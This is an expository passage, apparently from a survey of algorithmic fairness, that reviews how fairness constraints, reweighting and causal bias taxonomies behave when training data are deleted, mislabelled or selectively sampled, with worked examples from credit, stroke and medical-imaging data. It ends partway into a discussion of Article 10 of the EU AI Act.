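A common defence is to make the rule stricter by as much as people are likely to adapt. Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024), in *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, tested two versions on four datasets. The first moves the boundary by the average amount people can adapt. The second tries different amounts during training and keeps whichever gives the lowest error in the worst-off group. The two did about equally well on three of the datasets when every group could adapt equally. When smaller groups could adapt more, the first version's worst-group error was up to 2.17 times the second's on heart-failure records, 1.42 times on German credit and 1.17 times on COMPAS.

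The largest of these figures comes from the smallest dataset, which has 299 patients, about 90 of them in the test set. The method also requires knowing how far each group can adapt, which a bank would have to estimate. It uses this information only during training, and the finished classifier doesn't use group membership.

Another defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from examples that a program has altered to cause errors. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that this can widen differences in performance between classes, and that fairness corrections can leave under-represented groups more exposed to attack. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, measured the effects by sex on the Adult income data. Their attack changed six numerical features by up to 0.3 standard deviations each. The table gives the results for logistic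 regression. The gaps are men's rates minus women's, in percentage points, and a positive prediction means a high income.

| Training | Balanced accuracy under attack | Gap in positive predictions, no attack | Same gap under attack | Gap in true positive rates under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.1% | 19.0 | 23.9 | 14.0 |
| Adversarial | 71.9% | 18.5 | 19.2 | 16.1 |
| Adversarial, with a limit on the gap | 67.3% | 9.1 | 9.2 | −2.7 |

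Adversarial training prevented 86% of the attack's increase in the gap, but it barely changed the original 19-point gap. Adding a limit on the difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities cut the gap by about half, mostly by giving fewer men a positive prediction.

With the tightest limit that Rivas and Frank tried, the gap in positive predictions almost vanished, but the share of high earners the model correctly identified was about 20 percentage points higher among women than among men. Balanced accuracy fell to 59%, lower than with ordinary training. A small neural network showed the same reversal but lost less accuracy. The attack only roughly approximates evasion, because it pushes every prediction towards error and so makes high earners look poorer, whereas fraudsters change their features only in their own favour.

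## Deleted and mislabelled examples: which corrections work

A limit on the gap between groups, like the one Rivas and Frank added to adversarial training, usually lowers accuracy somewhat because it can rule out the most accurate classifier. This reasoning assumes that the data used to measure accuracy are correct. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that when the data are wrong for one group, a fairness constraint can lead to the classifier that is most accurate on the true data.

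### The model and its assumptions

The positive label in this model is something people want, such as a job or a loan. Group a's records are correct, while group b's can be damaged in three ways. Each positive example in group b stays in the data with probability β⁺, and each negative one with probability β⁻. Each remaining positive then gets a negative label with probability ν. Blum and Stangl call the deletions under-representation, but when β⁺ and β⁻ differ, they are the selective kind that changes a group's recorded prevalence. The chance of damage depends on a person's group and true label but not on the features, so among group b's true positives, an outstanding applicant's record is as likely to be deleted as a borderline one's.

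The goal is to find the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the true data. This classifier may use a different rule for each group. Blum and Stangl assume that it selects the same share of both groups, and that each person's true label differs from its prediction with the same probability η, which is below one half and is separate from label noise. The groups therefore have equal prevalence, and the best classifier satisfies equal opportunity, equalized odds and demographic parity on the true data. This avoids the conflicts between fairness measures that arose over COMPAS. Blum and Stangl admit that equal prevalence may be unrealistic in some settings, but think it plausible for some offences despite unequal arrest rates. They also assume unlimited data.

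### The best classifier on damaged records

Suppose groups a and b each have 400 qualified people and 600 unqualified ones, and the features separate them perfectly, so η is 0. The best classifier selects exactly the qualified people. The table shows how well it appears to perform when an employer checks it against the records.

| | Group a | Group b, half of positives deleted | Group b, half of positives relabelled |
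|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded positives | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Recorded negatives | 600 | 600 | 800 |
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Share selected | 40% | 25% | 40% |

The best classifier satisfies equal opportunity after either deletion or relabelling. Positives are deleted or relabelled regardless of their features, so the remaining positives are a random sample of all the positives, and the true positive rate does not change. Equalized odds holds only after deletion, because relabelling makes 200 qualified people count as false positives. Demographic parity holds only after relabelling, which removes nobody from the data.

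If the best classifier appears to violate a constraint in the records, an employer who enforces that constraint can't arrive at that classifier. With demographic parity after deletion, the employer makes the fewest errors on the records by selecting 40% of group b's remaining 800 people, which includes all 200 recorded positives and 120 unqualified people. Applied to the whole group, that rule selects 520 of 1,000 people, or 52%, compared with 40% of group a. With equalized odds after relabelling, the employer could keep the right rule for group b only by also selecting 150 unqualified people from group a.

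Even if the best classifier satisfies the constraint, another classifier that satisfies it may have fewer recorded errors. Suppose that three-quarters of group b's positives are relabelled as negatives. Selecting the group's 400 qualified people then produces 300 recorded errors, while rejecting the whole group produces only 100, so an employer without a constraint would reject everyone in group b. Equal opportunity prevents this because the employer would also have to reject everyone in group a, which adds 400 errors. Rejecting everyone in both groups therefore produces 500 recorded errors, compared with 300 for the best classifier. But if group a had only 400 people, 160 of them qualified, rejecting everyone would produce 260 recorded errors, fewer than the best classifier.

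Deletion alone does no harm in this example, with or without the constraint, because no qualified person has the same features as an unqualified one. If η is instead 0.25, 100 of the 400 people the best classifier selects from group b are unqualified. Deleting 80% of the group's positives then leaves 60 qualified people against those 100, and an unconstrained learner again rejects the whole group.

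### The theorem for equal opportunity

Let r be group b's share of the true population. Blum and Stangl prove that the classifier with the fewest recorded errors, among those that satisfy equal opportunity on the damaged data, is the best classifier on the true data if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β⁺(1 − 2ν) − ηβ⁻] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β⁻ − ηβ⁺(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

The first inequality means that the best classifier has fewer recorded errors than rejecting everybody would, and the second means that it has fewer than selecting everybody would. The proof shows that these two comparisons are enough. Any pair of rules that satisfies equal opportunity can be adjusted, without adding recorded errors, until both rules select too many people or both select too few, by the same amount. The number of recorded errors then changes linearly with that amount, so the minimum must be at one end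 of the range.

If group b makes up at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, the inequalities hold for any amount of deletion or relabelling short of 100%, so the employer doesn't need to know how many examples were deleted or relabelled.

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give another way to see why this works. If p(x) is a person's true chance of being positive, the damaged records for group b give

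P(Y*=1 | X=x) = (1 − ν) × p(x) / [p(x) + (1 − p(x)) × β⁻/β⁺].

The ranking within group b stays intact, as it does with the random label flips in the fraud data, so only the cut-off needs correcting, and the constraint does this. The theorem extends to cases where some people are harder to predict than others, as long as the two groups still have equal prevalence and the best classifier selects an equal share of each. For arbitrary data, it further requires either that the classifier can abstain on a small share of cases or that the best available classifier is already fair and robust.

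When the positive label is fraud, swapping the two labels turns the theorem into one about predictive equality, which means equal false positive rates. This would be the constraint to use if a bank's staff had randomly recorded honest older applicants as frauds. But the theorem would still apply only if the bank's two age groups had equal true fraud rates, which they did not.

### Reweighting the damaged group

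The table shows whether each correction can recover the best classifier, according to Blum and Stangl. For the two constraints marked "yes", recovery also depends on the inequalities.

| Correction | Positives deleted | Positives relabelled | Deletion and relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Yes | No | No |
| Demographic parity | No | No (doubtful) | No |
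| Reweighting group b | Yes | Yes | No |

Reweighting gives group b's recorded positives extra weight until they make up the same share of the group as in group a. If half of the positives are deleted, each remaining one counts twice, which restores the original ratio of 400 positives to 600 negatives. If half are instead relabelled as negative, each remaining positive counts 2.67 times. The qualified people in group b then have a total positive weight of 533 against 200 for their negative labels, so the learner selects them.

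The method fails when relabelling and deletion offset each other. Suppose that half of group b's true positives are relabelled as negative and 500 of its 600 true negatives are deleted. Of the 500 remaining records, 200 (40%) are labelled positive, the same share as in group a, so there seems to be nothing to correct. But half of the qualified people in group b have negative labels, and with slightly more relabelling the learner would reject the whole group. Equal opportunity still works, because rejecting everyone in group b would again mean rejecting everyone in group a.

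### The disagreement over demographic parity

Demographic parity can fail when examples are deleted, as Blum and Stangl show, but it seems to recover the best classifier from relabelling alone under the same condition as equal opportunity. Relabelling doesn't change the share of people selected, as the earlier table shows. The proof for equal opportunity also still works, because among rules that select equal shares of each group, the only alternatives to rule out are again selecting everybody and selecting nobody. Blum and Stangl write that demographic parity has similar limitations in the two cases, but their counterexample involves only deletion.

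Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *How to be fair?*. They imagine a fair world that satisfies some fairness criterion, and a biased process that turns it into the recorded data. If the fair world has equal prevalence and the process only relabels examples, the true probabilities satisfy demographic parity on the recorded data, because relabelling doesn't change the features. If the process instead deletes positives from one group, the true probabilities no longer satisfy demographic parity, unless the features are unrelated to the label. A model forced to satisfy demographic parity then overcorrects, as the employer did by selecting 52% of group b.

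This explains the results of an experiment in *Unlocking fairness* (Wick and colleagues, 2019), which Favier and colleagues reanalyse. Wick and colleagues generated fair data, damaged it by relabelling or deleting examples, trained models with and without fairness corrections, and tested them on the fair data. Accuracy and fairness improved together, contrary to the usual idea of a trade-off. Penalizing the demographic parity gap worked well after relabelling. After deletion, it failed unless they measured the gap on a separate, undamaged sample of people, which did not need labels. An employer that had kept every application form could measure the gap in the same way.

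All three teams considered worlds where prevalence is equal across groups, so different assumptions about prevalence don't explain their different verdicts on relabelling. Equal prevalence is still an essential assumption, because without it demographic parity would be the wrong target even if every label were correct. Wick and colleagues also assumed that the label doesn't depend on the group once the features are known. Favier and colleagues study this second assumption separately, and on its own it allows the groups to differ in prevalence.

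Wick and colleagues found that reweighting helped with deletion but not with relabelling, whereas Blum and Stangl prove that it can help with both. The results differ because the methods do. Wick and colleagues used "reweighing" (Kamiran and Calders, 2012), which adjusts both groups to the overall prevalence, while Blum and Stangl adjust group b to match group a. Suppose again that 40% of each group is qualified, the groups are equal in size, and half of group b's positives are relabelled as negative, but now people's chances of being qualified vary continuously. The best rule selects anyone with a chance above 50%. Reweighing leads to cut-offs of 61% for group a and 74% for group b. Blum and Stangl's version gives 50% and 55%, a small error that makes no difference in their model, where everyone's chance is either η or 1 − η.

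Favier and colleagues then ran their own simulations, ten times for each level of damage. Adversarial debiasing, which penalizes a model if a second model can guess the group from its predictions, did best when labels had been changed but did poorly when examples had been deleted. Reweighing did worse than expected even with deletion, the case that suits it in theory. They suspect this is because the random forests they used respond less to weights.

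### Recognizing the damage from the data

Relabelling can leave detectable signs in the data, according to Favier and colleagues. In an invented dataset of job applicants, every man with a doctorate has a positive label and no man with only a bachelor's degree does. Random relabelling of men would have broken one of these patterns, so the men's labels must be correct, and 45 of the 63 men (71%) are qualified. Among women with doctorates, two-thirds have positive labels, so at most a third of the qualified women can have been relabelled as negative. Ten of the 37 women have positive labels, so at most 15 (41%) are qualified. Because this is below the men's rate, relabelling can't explain the data if men and women are equally qualified overall.

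But if qualification depends only on the degree and not on sex, relabelling explains the data well, because women's chance of a positive label is two-thirds of men's at every degree level. We can't tell from the data which assumption is right. Deletion is even harder to rule out. Favier and colleagues prove that if the groups truly have equal prevalence, some pattern of deletion could have produced any dataset. Their tests also require exact probabilities for every combination of features, which real samples don't provide.

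### How much data recovery takes

Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested the theorem on limited data. They simulated people with three features, put 20% of them in group b, set η at 0.4 and deleted some of group b's positives. They then trained a logistic regression with and without an equalized odds constraint. For each model, they counted how often its predictions on new data with no deletions matched those of the best classifier. They repeated each simulation 50 times.

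| Training examples before deletion | Average agreement with the best classifier, with the constraint |
|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% |

With 300 examples and 90% of group b's positives deleted, agreement within group b was only about 64%. This is not surprising, because the group would have had about 30 positives before the deletion and 3 after. Even with 3,000 examples, the model without a constraint did better than the constrained one when 20% or less of the positives were missing. A small employer whose records are missing few positives might do better without the constraint, although the labels here were unusually unpredictable, with η at 0.4.

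Equal prevalence mattered more than the amount of data. Akpinar and colleagues next used 30,000 training examples, deleted 40% of group b's positives, and used a setting where the best classifier selected 80% of group a and 50% of group b. The constrained model matched the best classifier's predictions for only 42% of group b, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The best classifier no longer had equal true positive rates across the two groups, so the constraint excluded it.

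The constraint also failed when labels in group b were noisier or less noisy than those in group a. This fits Blum and Stangl's conclusion about equalized odds but doesn't test their more favourable conclusion about equal opportunity. When a feature was missing for part of group b, agreement stayed above 95% for most of the proportions tested, but it fell to 63.5% when the feature was missing for the whole group.

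### Label errors in both directions

Equal opportunity can fail too if some negatives are recorded as positives. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) give an example in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*. Half of each group is qualified, and the same rule must be used for both groups. Group a's labels are correct, but a quarter of group b's are wrong, in both directions. Without a constraint, the rule with the fewest recorded errors selects all the qualified people in group a and two-thirds of those in group b. When equal opportunity is enforced on the recorded labels, the resulting rule selects only half of the qualified people in group a and still two-thirds of those in group b. According to the recorded labels, it selects 50% of the qualified people in each group, so the employer would believe that the constraint had worked.

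A formula from Sharma and Deshpande identifies the cause:

recorded TPR = P(Y=1 | Y*=1) × TPR + P(Y=0 | Y*=1) × FPR.

In group b, a quarter of the people recorded as positive are not qualified. A perfect classifier therefore has a recorded true positive rate of 75% in group b and 100% in group a, so it violates the constraint even if each group can have its own rule. In Blum and Stangl's model, nobody is wrongly recorded as positive, so the second term is zero.

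In experiments on real datasets, Wang and colleagues found that enforcing equal opportunity without allowing for label noise could produce classifiers that could not tell positives from negatives. They then estimated each group's label error rates and used them to correct both the count of the classifier's errors and the constraint, which improved accuracy and fairness. *Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes a training objective that needs neither known label error rates nor an explicit constraint. However, it assumes that the features are unrelated to the group, which is false when any of them act as proxies for it.

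### Methods compared on real datasets

Developers usually choose among ready-made methods in fairness toolkits. Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, tested nine of them on Adult, COMPAS, German credit, a bank-marketing dataset and synthetic data. For each dataset, they made 100 training sets by deleting different amounts of data and ten by relabelling different amounts, and left the test data unchanged.

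Many of the methods became less accurate and less fair as the damage to the data increased, and plain logistic regression was often more stable and sometimes fairer. Three methods were stable: reweighing, an adaptive version of it that updates the weights during training, and exponentiated gradient, which chooses at random among several classifiers to satisfy a constraint. The non-random version of exponentiated gradient was very unstable.

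Stability is a weaker result than recovery, because a classifier that rejected everybody would be perfectly stable. The test labels can also be a problem. In COMPAS, for example, they record arrests rather than crimes. Sharma and colleagues prove a guarantee for reweighing, but it is loose. Even with unlimited data and four equally large combinations of group and label, it only limits the error to 16 times the lowest possible. If the best classifier is wrong 10% of the time, that limit is 160%.

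*FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) shows that results can change a lot when nobody knows what is wrong with the data. It first tested twelve methods on synthetic medical data, with a bias built into each dataset to suit a particular method. Single methods reduced the equalized odds gap by an average of 1.75 percentage points, and combinations by 3.3 points, with a small loss of accuracy.

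They then tried the methods on real records of 11,160 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, to predict who would have a stroke within two years. Single methods reduced the equalized odds gap between groups defined by race and sex in 22.3% of runs, and on average the gap grew by 7.2 points. Combinations of methods reduced it in 26.2% of runs, but on average the gap grew by 16.3 points. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* likewise identifies cases where constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

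In the stroke data, the training and test patients also differed. Souligne and colleagues trained the models on patients from some US states and tested them on later patients from others. The stroke rate was 7.1% among the training patients and 14.8% among the test patients. A method that fitted the training patients could easily have been wrong for the test patients.

Some combinations did seem to work. Reweighing followed by an ensemble trained on balanced samples cut a random forest's gap from 6.3 points to 1.4 with almost no loss of accuracy. But the test set probably contained only about 50 strokes among Black men and 50 among Black women, so chance alone could shift a true positive rate by 7 points. Souligne and colleagues also chose this combination from many they had tried on the same patients, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. A hospital would therefore need to check it on new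 patients.

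## Medical imaging: classifying dataset bias by its cause

The correction methods failed to narrow the gap between groups in most runs on the stroke records, although they had done better on synthetic data with known biases. Hospitals seldom know what is wrong with their data. They may see from their records that a disease is rarer in one group but not know why. In 2023 Jones and colleagues proposed classifying biases in medical images by their causes, because two biases can look the same in the data but need different corrections.

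### The diagram and the "no-bias" criterion

A causal diagram connects variables with arrows that run from cause to effect. In the simplest diagram for medical images, the patient's disease Y produces visible signs in the image X and leads a doctor or a program to record a label, Y*. The patient's group G produces other features of X, such as skin colour in a photograph of a lesion.

With no other arrows, the group signs are useless for predicting the label once the disease signs are known:

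P(Y* | disease signs, group signs) = P(Y* | disease signs).

Jones and colleagues call this the "no-bias" criterion. A model trained on data that meet this criterion may still be less accurate for one group, for example because the data included too few examples from that group. They call this algorithmic bias, meaning the errors of an imperfect model, whereas dataset bias would affect even a model that fitted its training data perfectly.

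A path from G to the disease, to the disease signs or to the label breaks the criterion, which gives three families of bias:

- In a **prevalence disparity**, the disease is more common in one group, so P(Y | G) differs.
- In a **presentation disparity**, the same disease looks different in different groups, so P(disease signs | Y, G) differs.
- In an **annotation disparity**, people with the same condition get different labels, so P(Y* | Y, G) differs.

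Group and illness can be linked without one directly causing the other. If both affect who reaches a clinic, they become related in the clinic's records even if they are unrelated in the population.

### Fair and unfair pathways

Any of these disparities can be a real difference that a good model should use or a distortion it should ignore. Jones and colleagues suggest imagining the model being used in an unbiased setting and asking whether the causal path behind the disparity would still exist. If it would not, the path is probably unfair. They give an example of each kind.

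| Family | Fair pathway | Unfair pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Older people have a higher risk of Alzheimer's disease, which a model predicts from brain scans | Some racial groups have less access to the dermatology clinics that supply the data |
| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density | Clinics in some places refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage of disease |
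| Annotation | Doctors consider age when diagnosing osteoporosis, because the disease is more common in older people | A program extracts labels from X-ray reports and makes more mistakes in one language than in another |

In the ultrasound example, a model could recognize the location from marks left by the local scanner and learn to predict advanced disease there. It would then do badly at a hospital with a different referral policy.

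Their procedure for choosing a correction has three steps:

1. Identify the disparity. Does the disease look different between groups, is it more common in one, or do similar people get different labels?
2. Decide whether the pathway is fair. Is there a known biological reason for it, will it persist where the hospital uses the model, and would a medical ethicist accept its use?
3. Choose the correction and the fairness measure.

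If the pathway is fair, ordinary training is usually appropriate, and giving the model the patient's group may help. Error rates may still differ, because a disease that looks different in two groups may be harder to detect in one of them. If the pathway is unfair, the correction depends on the family of bias. For prevalence, the paper recommends collecting more data, rebalancing it or hiding group information from the model. For annotation, it suggests relabelling all the images under one policy, because correcting labels by algorithm requires strong assumptions about how the errors arose. For presentation, it identifies no general remedy except better data.

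Their advice on fairness measures is less convincing. They favour measures such as equal opportunity for fair pathways and measures such as demographic parity for unfair ones. But when the unfairness consists of missing positives, equal opportunity can recover the best classifier in Blum and Stangl's model, while demographic parity overcorrects.

### One set of records, three histories

Jones and colleagues argue that, for any dataset, someone could draw opposing causal diagrams that fit it equally well but call for different corrections. They call this the "no fair lunch" problem, after the "no free lunch" theorems in machine learning, which imply that no method is best for every problem.

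Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 people from each of two groups. Its doctors have diagnosed a lung disease in 200 members of group a (20%) and 100 members of group b (10%). The only feature is a shadow on the X-ray. In both groups, the shadow appears in 80% of the people recorded as sick and 10% of those recorded as healthy. At least three histories could have produced these records.

The first is that the records are right and the disease is half as common in group b.

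In the second, 20% of group b are sick, but doctors missed half of the cases. The disease often casts no shadow in this group, and 90 of the 100 cases they missed had no shadow.

In the third, every label is correct and 20% of group b in the wider population are sick. But sick members of the group are only 4/9 as likely as healthy members to get an X-ray at this hospital, which lowers the prevalence in its records to 10%.

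| | Disease is rarer in b | Half of b's cases missed | b's sick people sampled less |
|---|---|---|---|
| True prevalence in group b | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| True chance of disease with a shadow, group b | 47% | 53% | 67% |
| True chance of disease without a shadow, group b | 2% | 13% | 5% |
| Correction | None | Relabel | Reweight, or sample more sick people |

A model that fits the records perfectly and uses group membership will estimate 47% and 2%, whichever history is true. Those estimates are correct only if the first history is true.

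Reweighting would count each recorded case in group b 2.25 times, which raises the group's prevalence to 20% and the two estimates to 67% and 5%. If the third history is true, this corrects the model exactly. If the first is true, the model was already right, and reweighting makes it overestimate the risk for everyone in group b. If the second is true, the new estimate is too high for people with a shadow and far too low for people without one, because the missed patients still count as healthy.

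If doctors had instead missed cases at random, about 18% of the people recorded as healthy in group b would have a shadow, compared with 10% in group a. Even that difference would not prove that doctors had missed anyone, because scars from an earlier illness could leave the same shadows on healthy people's lungs. In that case, the labels would be correct and the bias would be a presentation disparity.

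### Evidence that would decide

The hospital could tell the three histories apart with two checks that use information from outside its records. The first is to retest a random sample of the people in group b whom it recorded as healthy. If doctors missed half the cases, one in nine of these people is sick, and a sample of 50 would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. In the other two histories, the retest would find no sick people. The hospital would need a better test, such as a CT scan, because rereading the same X-rays would miss most of the cases that cast no shadow.

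The second check is to measure the true prevalence in the population. Testing 200 randomly chosen members of group b would normally be enough to tell a prevalence of 10% from one of 20%, since the typical error would be two or three percentage points. National statistics would be cheaper, but they may have the same faults as the hospital's data if they count only diagnosed patients. *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, a study of electronic health records, notes that under-diagnosis and poor access to insurance can distort estimates of how common a condition is in vulnerable groups.

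| | No missed cases in the retest | Missed cases in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Population prevalence 10% | Disease is rarer in b | Some other history |
| Population prevalence 20% | b's sick people sampled less | Half of b's cases missed |

Neither check would show whether a real difference is fair. If group a has twice as much lung disease because its members live near a polluting factory, the hospital should still expect more disease in that group when making diagnoses. A health authority deciding where to spend money might see the same difference as an injustice to correct.

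Relabelling can help identify the cause of bias, as with the breast scans in an earlier section. Researchers commonly attributed models' poorer results in younger women to denser breast tissue, which would be a presentation disparity. Parikh and colleagues could test whether the labels also contributed only because radiologists had drawn a second set of outlines. Clinical trials can also help identify causes. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) compares a treatment's effect in health records with its effect in a randomized trial, then uses how the discrepancy varies between patients to distinguish among possible causes of bias.

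Statistical tests on the records can rule out some explanations. Pfohl and colleagues describe a test for whether groups differ only in prevalence. If they do, a model without access to group membership has the same error rates in each group. The invented hospital's records pass this test because the shadow is equally common in both groups among people with the same recorded label. In the second history, it would be wrong to conclude that the groups differ only in prevalence, because the disease looks different in group b. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that selection can invalidate both such tests and ordinary comparisons between groups, unless someone makes an explicit assumption about how the selection worked.

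According to *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026), comparing data from different settings, which could be hospitals or time periods, can distinguish unbiased data from data affected by selection bias or hidden confounding (an unrecorded common cause). In unbiased data, the processes that produce each variable change independently from one setting to another. With selection, a change in who enters the data makes several of these processes appear to change together. An algorithm based on this idea correctly distinguished selection from confounding in data on cell signalling. Selection can therefore sometimes be detected, but a hospital with one set of records has nothing to compare, and the method does not cover wrong labels.

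### Hiding the group from the model

Researchers can also test whether the cause of a bias affects how well a correction works. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) does this for fair representation learning, which trains a neural network to keep information about the patient's group out of its internal summary of an image. Usually, researchers train a second network to predict the group from the summary, and train the first to make those predictions fail. The method's inventors wanted to enforce demographic parity, but other researchers have since used it in the hope of making predictions more accurate for every group.

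The 2024 paper proves that this hope can't be fulfilled when new patients resemble those in the training data. A well-trained ordinary model uses group information only if it helps predict the label, so there is something to remove only if the training data are biased. Removing the information is harmless only if it doesn't help predict labels in the test data, so the test data must be unbiased. Both conditions can't hold if the training and test data have the same distribution. Researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test data, so the proof explains why the method has rarely beaten ordinary training in their comparisons. The proof assumes that an ordinary model ignores irrelevant information, which may not hold when there are few examples.

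The experiments used five datasets of chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs, in eleven combinations of dataset and protected attribute. In each combination, the researchers damaged the training data for half of one group's positive cases. They made the images less sharp to create a presentation disparity, deleted the cases to create a prevalence disparity, or relabelled them as negative to create an annotation disparity. They trained 660 models and tested them on undamaged data.

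Fair representation learning never clearly improved accuracy for either group when the data was undamaged. When one group's data was damaged, the method helped that group mainly if the images were blurred and the groups were easy to tell apart. It gave little benefit after deletion or mislabelling, and it made the models substantially less accurate for both groups where the groups were hard to tell apart. A second version of the method, which hides the group only among people with the same label, showed the same trends.

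The paper doesn't explain in detail why blurring was different, but the design suggests a reason. Only sick members of one group had blurred images, so an ordinary model could learn to associate blur with disease and miss disease in sharp images. Blur also reveals the group, so training a network to hide the group may reduce its reliance on blur. Deletion instead makes disease rarer in one group's records, so signs of disease become evidence that a patient belongs to the other group. Hiding the group may then require the network to discard some of the information it needs for diagnosis.

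These results weaken the 2023 paper's advice to consider hiding group information when a prevalence disparity is unfair. They are also less favourable than Favier and colleagues' simulations, in which a similar method did best after relabelling. One possible reason is that those simulations started from groups with equal prevalence. The 2024 experiments treated the original medical datasets as unbiased, but *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* reports a prevalence disparity in one of them, the chest X-ray collection CheXpert. The "undamaged" test data may therefore already have been biased.

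### Classifying by pattern, cause or stage

A third way to classify biases is by the stage of development at which they enter. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) introduces this approach with two engineers. One finds that a smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's, and solves the problem by adding pictures of women. The other has a model that underrates female job candidates, but adding more examples of women changes nothing because the same prejudiced assessors rated them.

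They distinguish six sources of harm. Historical bias exists when data accurately reflect a world that people don't want a model to reproduce. In 2018, 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives were women, and people may disagree about whether an image search for "CEO" should show the same share. Representation bias enters when developers collect too few examples of some people. Measurement bias enters when the features and labels developers choose or record are poor stand-ins for what they want to know.

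The other three kinds of bias arise later. Aggregation bias comes from using one model for groups in which the same features mean different things. For example, HbA1c, a blood measure used to diagnose diabetes, differs between ethnic groups in complex ways. Evaluation bias comes from unsuitable test data or measures. Deployment bias comes from using a model for something it was not built to do, such as setting the length of a sentence with a score meant to predict crime. Suresh and Guttag (2021) later extended the list to seven in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*.

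The table shows roughly how these categories correspond to the statistical categories of Pombal and colleagues and the causal categories of Jones and colleagues.

| Statistical pattern | Cause | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence disparity | Prevalence disparity, from a real difference or from selection | Historical bias if the difference is real but unwanted; representation bias if it comes from sampling |
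| Class-conditional disparity | Presentation disparity | Aggregation bias if one model serves both groups; measurement bias if equipment or procedures differ |
| Noisy labels | Annotation disparity | Measurement bias |
| Group-size disparity | Not a dataset bias in itself | Representation bias if a group has too few examples |
| Train-test disparity | An unfair pathway that is absent where the model is used | Representation or evaluation bias |
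| No equivalent | No equivalent | Deployment bias |

The three systems classify the invented hospital differently. Its recorded labels show a prevalence disparity in all three histories, and the statistical classification can't distinguish the histories without the true labels. In the causal classification, the second history combines presentation and annotation disparities, while the first and third are both prevalence disparities, one fair and one unfair. In the classification by stage, the second history involves measurement bias and the third involves representation bias. The first involves historical bias only if the real difference is unwanted.

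That last judgment depends on a person's worldview, as in the recidivism debate. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* lists historical, measurement, representation and omitted-variable bias, and points out that historical bias exists only if one assumes the groups should have been equal.

Classifying bias by stage helps researchers decide where to intervene, as the two engineers' results show, and can also cover problems outside the dataset. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, sorted the biases reported in studies of diagnostic AI. Data representation accounted for 38%, algorithm design for 21%, labels for 19%, deployment and feedback loops for 12%, and evaluation or reporting gaps for 10%. These figures measure how often researchers reported each problem, not how much harm it caused.

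Developers can calculate most of the statistical classification's categories directly, but the classification also makes it easy to mistake a real difference between groups for label noise. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, discussed in the first section, makes this mistake by treating any dependence of P(Y | X) on the group as label noise. By this definition, the hospital would have noisy labels even if the disease is truly rarer in group b and every diagnosis is correct. The hospital might then pay for relabelling or change correct diagnoses.

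The mistake would be common because, in Pfohl and colleagues' analysis, when the disease causes the features, P(Y | X) generally depends on the group if either prevalence or presentation differs. It is also easy to make, because P(Y | X, G) is a factor of P(X, Y | G) and so seems to need its own type of bias. The definition appears in an appendix, and the paper's experiments on ensembles don't rely on it. Pombal and colleagues' original definition avoids the problem by comparing recorded labels with true ones, but calculating it requires more than the recorded labels.

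### When nobody knows the cause

Developers often don't know enough about their data to draw a causal diagram. Many use public datasets and cannot find out who referred the patients, which scanners the hospitals used or how the labels were chosen. Jones and colleagues accept this objection but reply that every method of measuring or correcting bias depends on causal and ethical assumptions, so it is better to state them. A hospital that reweights its data, for example, implicitly assumes that its labels are right and its sampling is wrong.

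Assumptions can't be avoided, as the reply says, but that doesn't help a developer choose the correct ones. A hospital that draws the wrong diagram will choose the wrong correction, just as one that draws none will. But other people can check a diagram. Jones and Glocker argue for assumptions that are "explicit and falsifiable", and the hospital's three histories meet that standard because each predicts different results from a retest and a population survey. Drawing the diagram can also show the developer what to ask the people who collected the data.

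Real datasets may be harder to diagram than these examples. In their 2023 paper, Jones and colleagues consider one pathway at a time and mostly assume that the disease causes both the image and the label. In segmentation, an annotator draws the outline by looking at the image, so an arrow from the image to the label may be more accurate. A dataset can also have fair and unfair pathways at once. For example, age might raise the risk of a disease that doctors also overlook in older patients. A model would then need to use age to estimate risk without reproducing the missed diagnoses, and Jones and colleagues knew of no image-analysis method that could do both.

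## Checking a real dataset: the Data Bias Profile and the EU AI Act

A developer who can't draw a causal diagram may still have a legal duty to check the data for bias. In the European Union, this duty comes from Article 10 of the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Article 10 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that score people's credit, rank job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. A lender's model of who will default would count as high-risk, but the bank's fraud models probably would not, because the Act's credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The duty falls on the company that puts the system on the market (the provider), not on the organization that uses it (the deployer).

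### What Article 10 covers

The article covers the data used to train a model, to validate it (choose between versions) and to test it. These data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The European Commission's *Article 10*, an official web version of the text, includes a short summary that omits "to the best extent possible". The summary has no legal force, but the omission matters because few large datasets are free of errors.

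The table matches the duties to the conditions in the first section.

| Duty in Article 10 | Condition it addresses | What it may miss |
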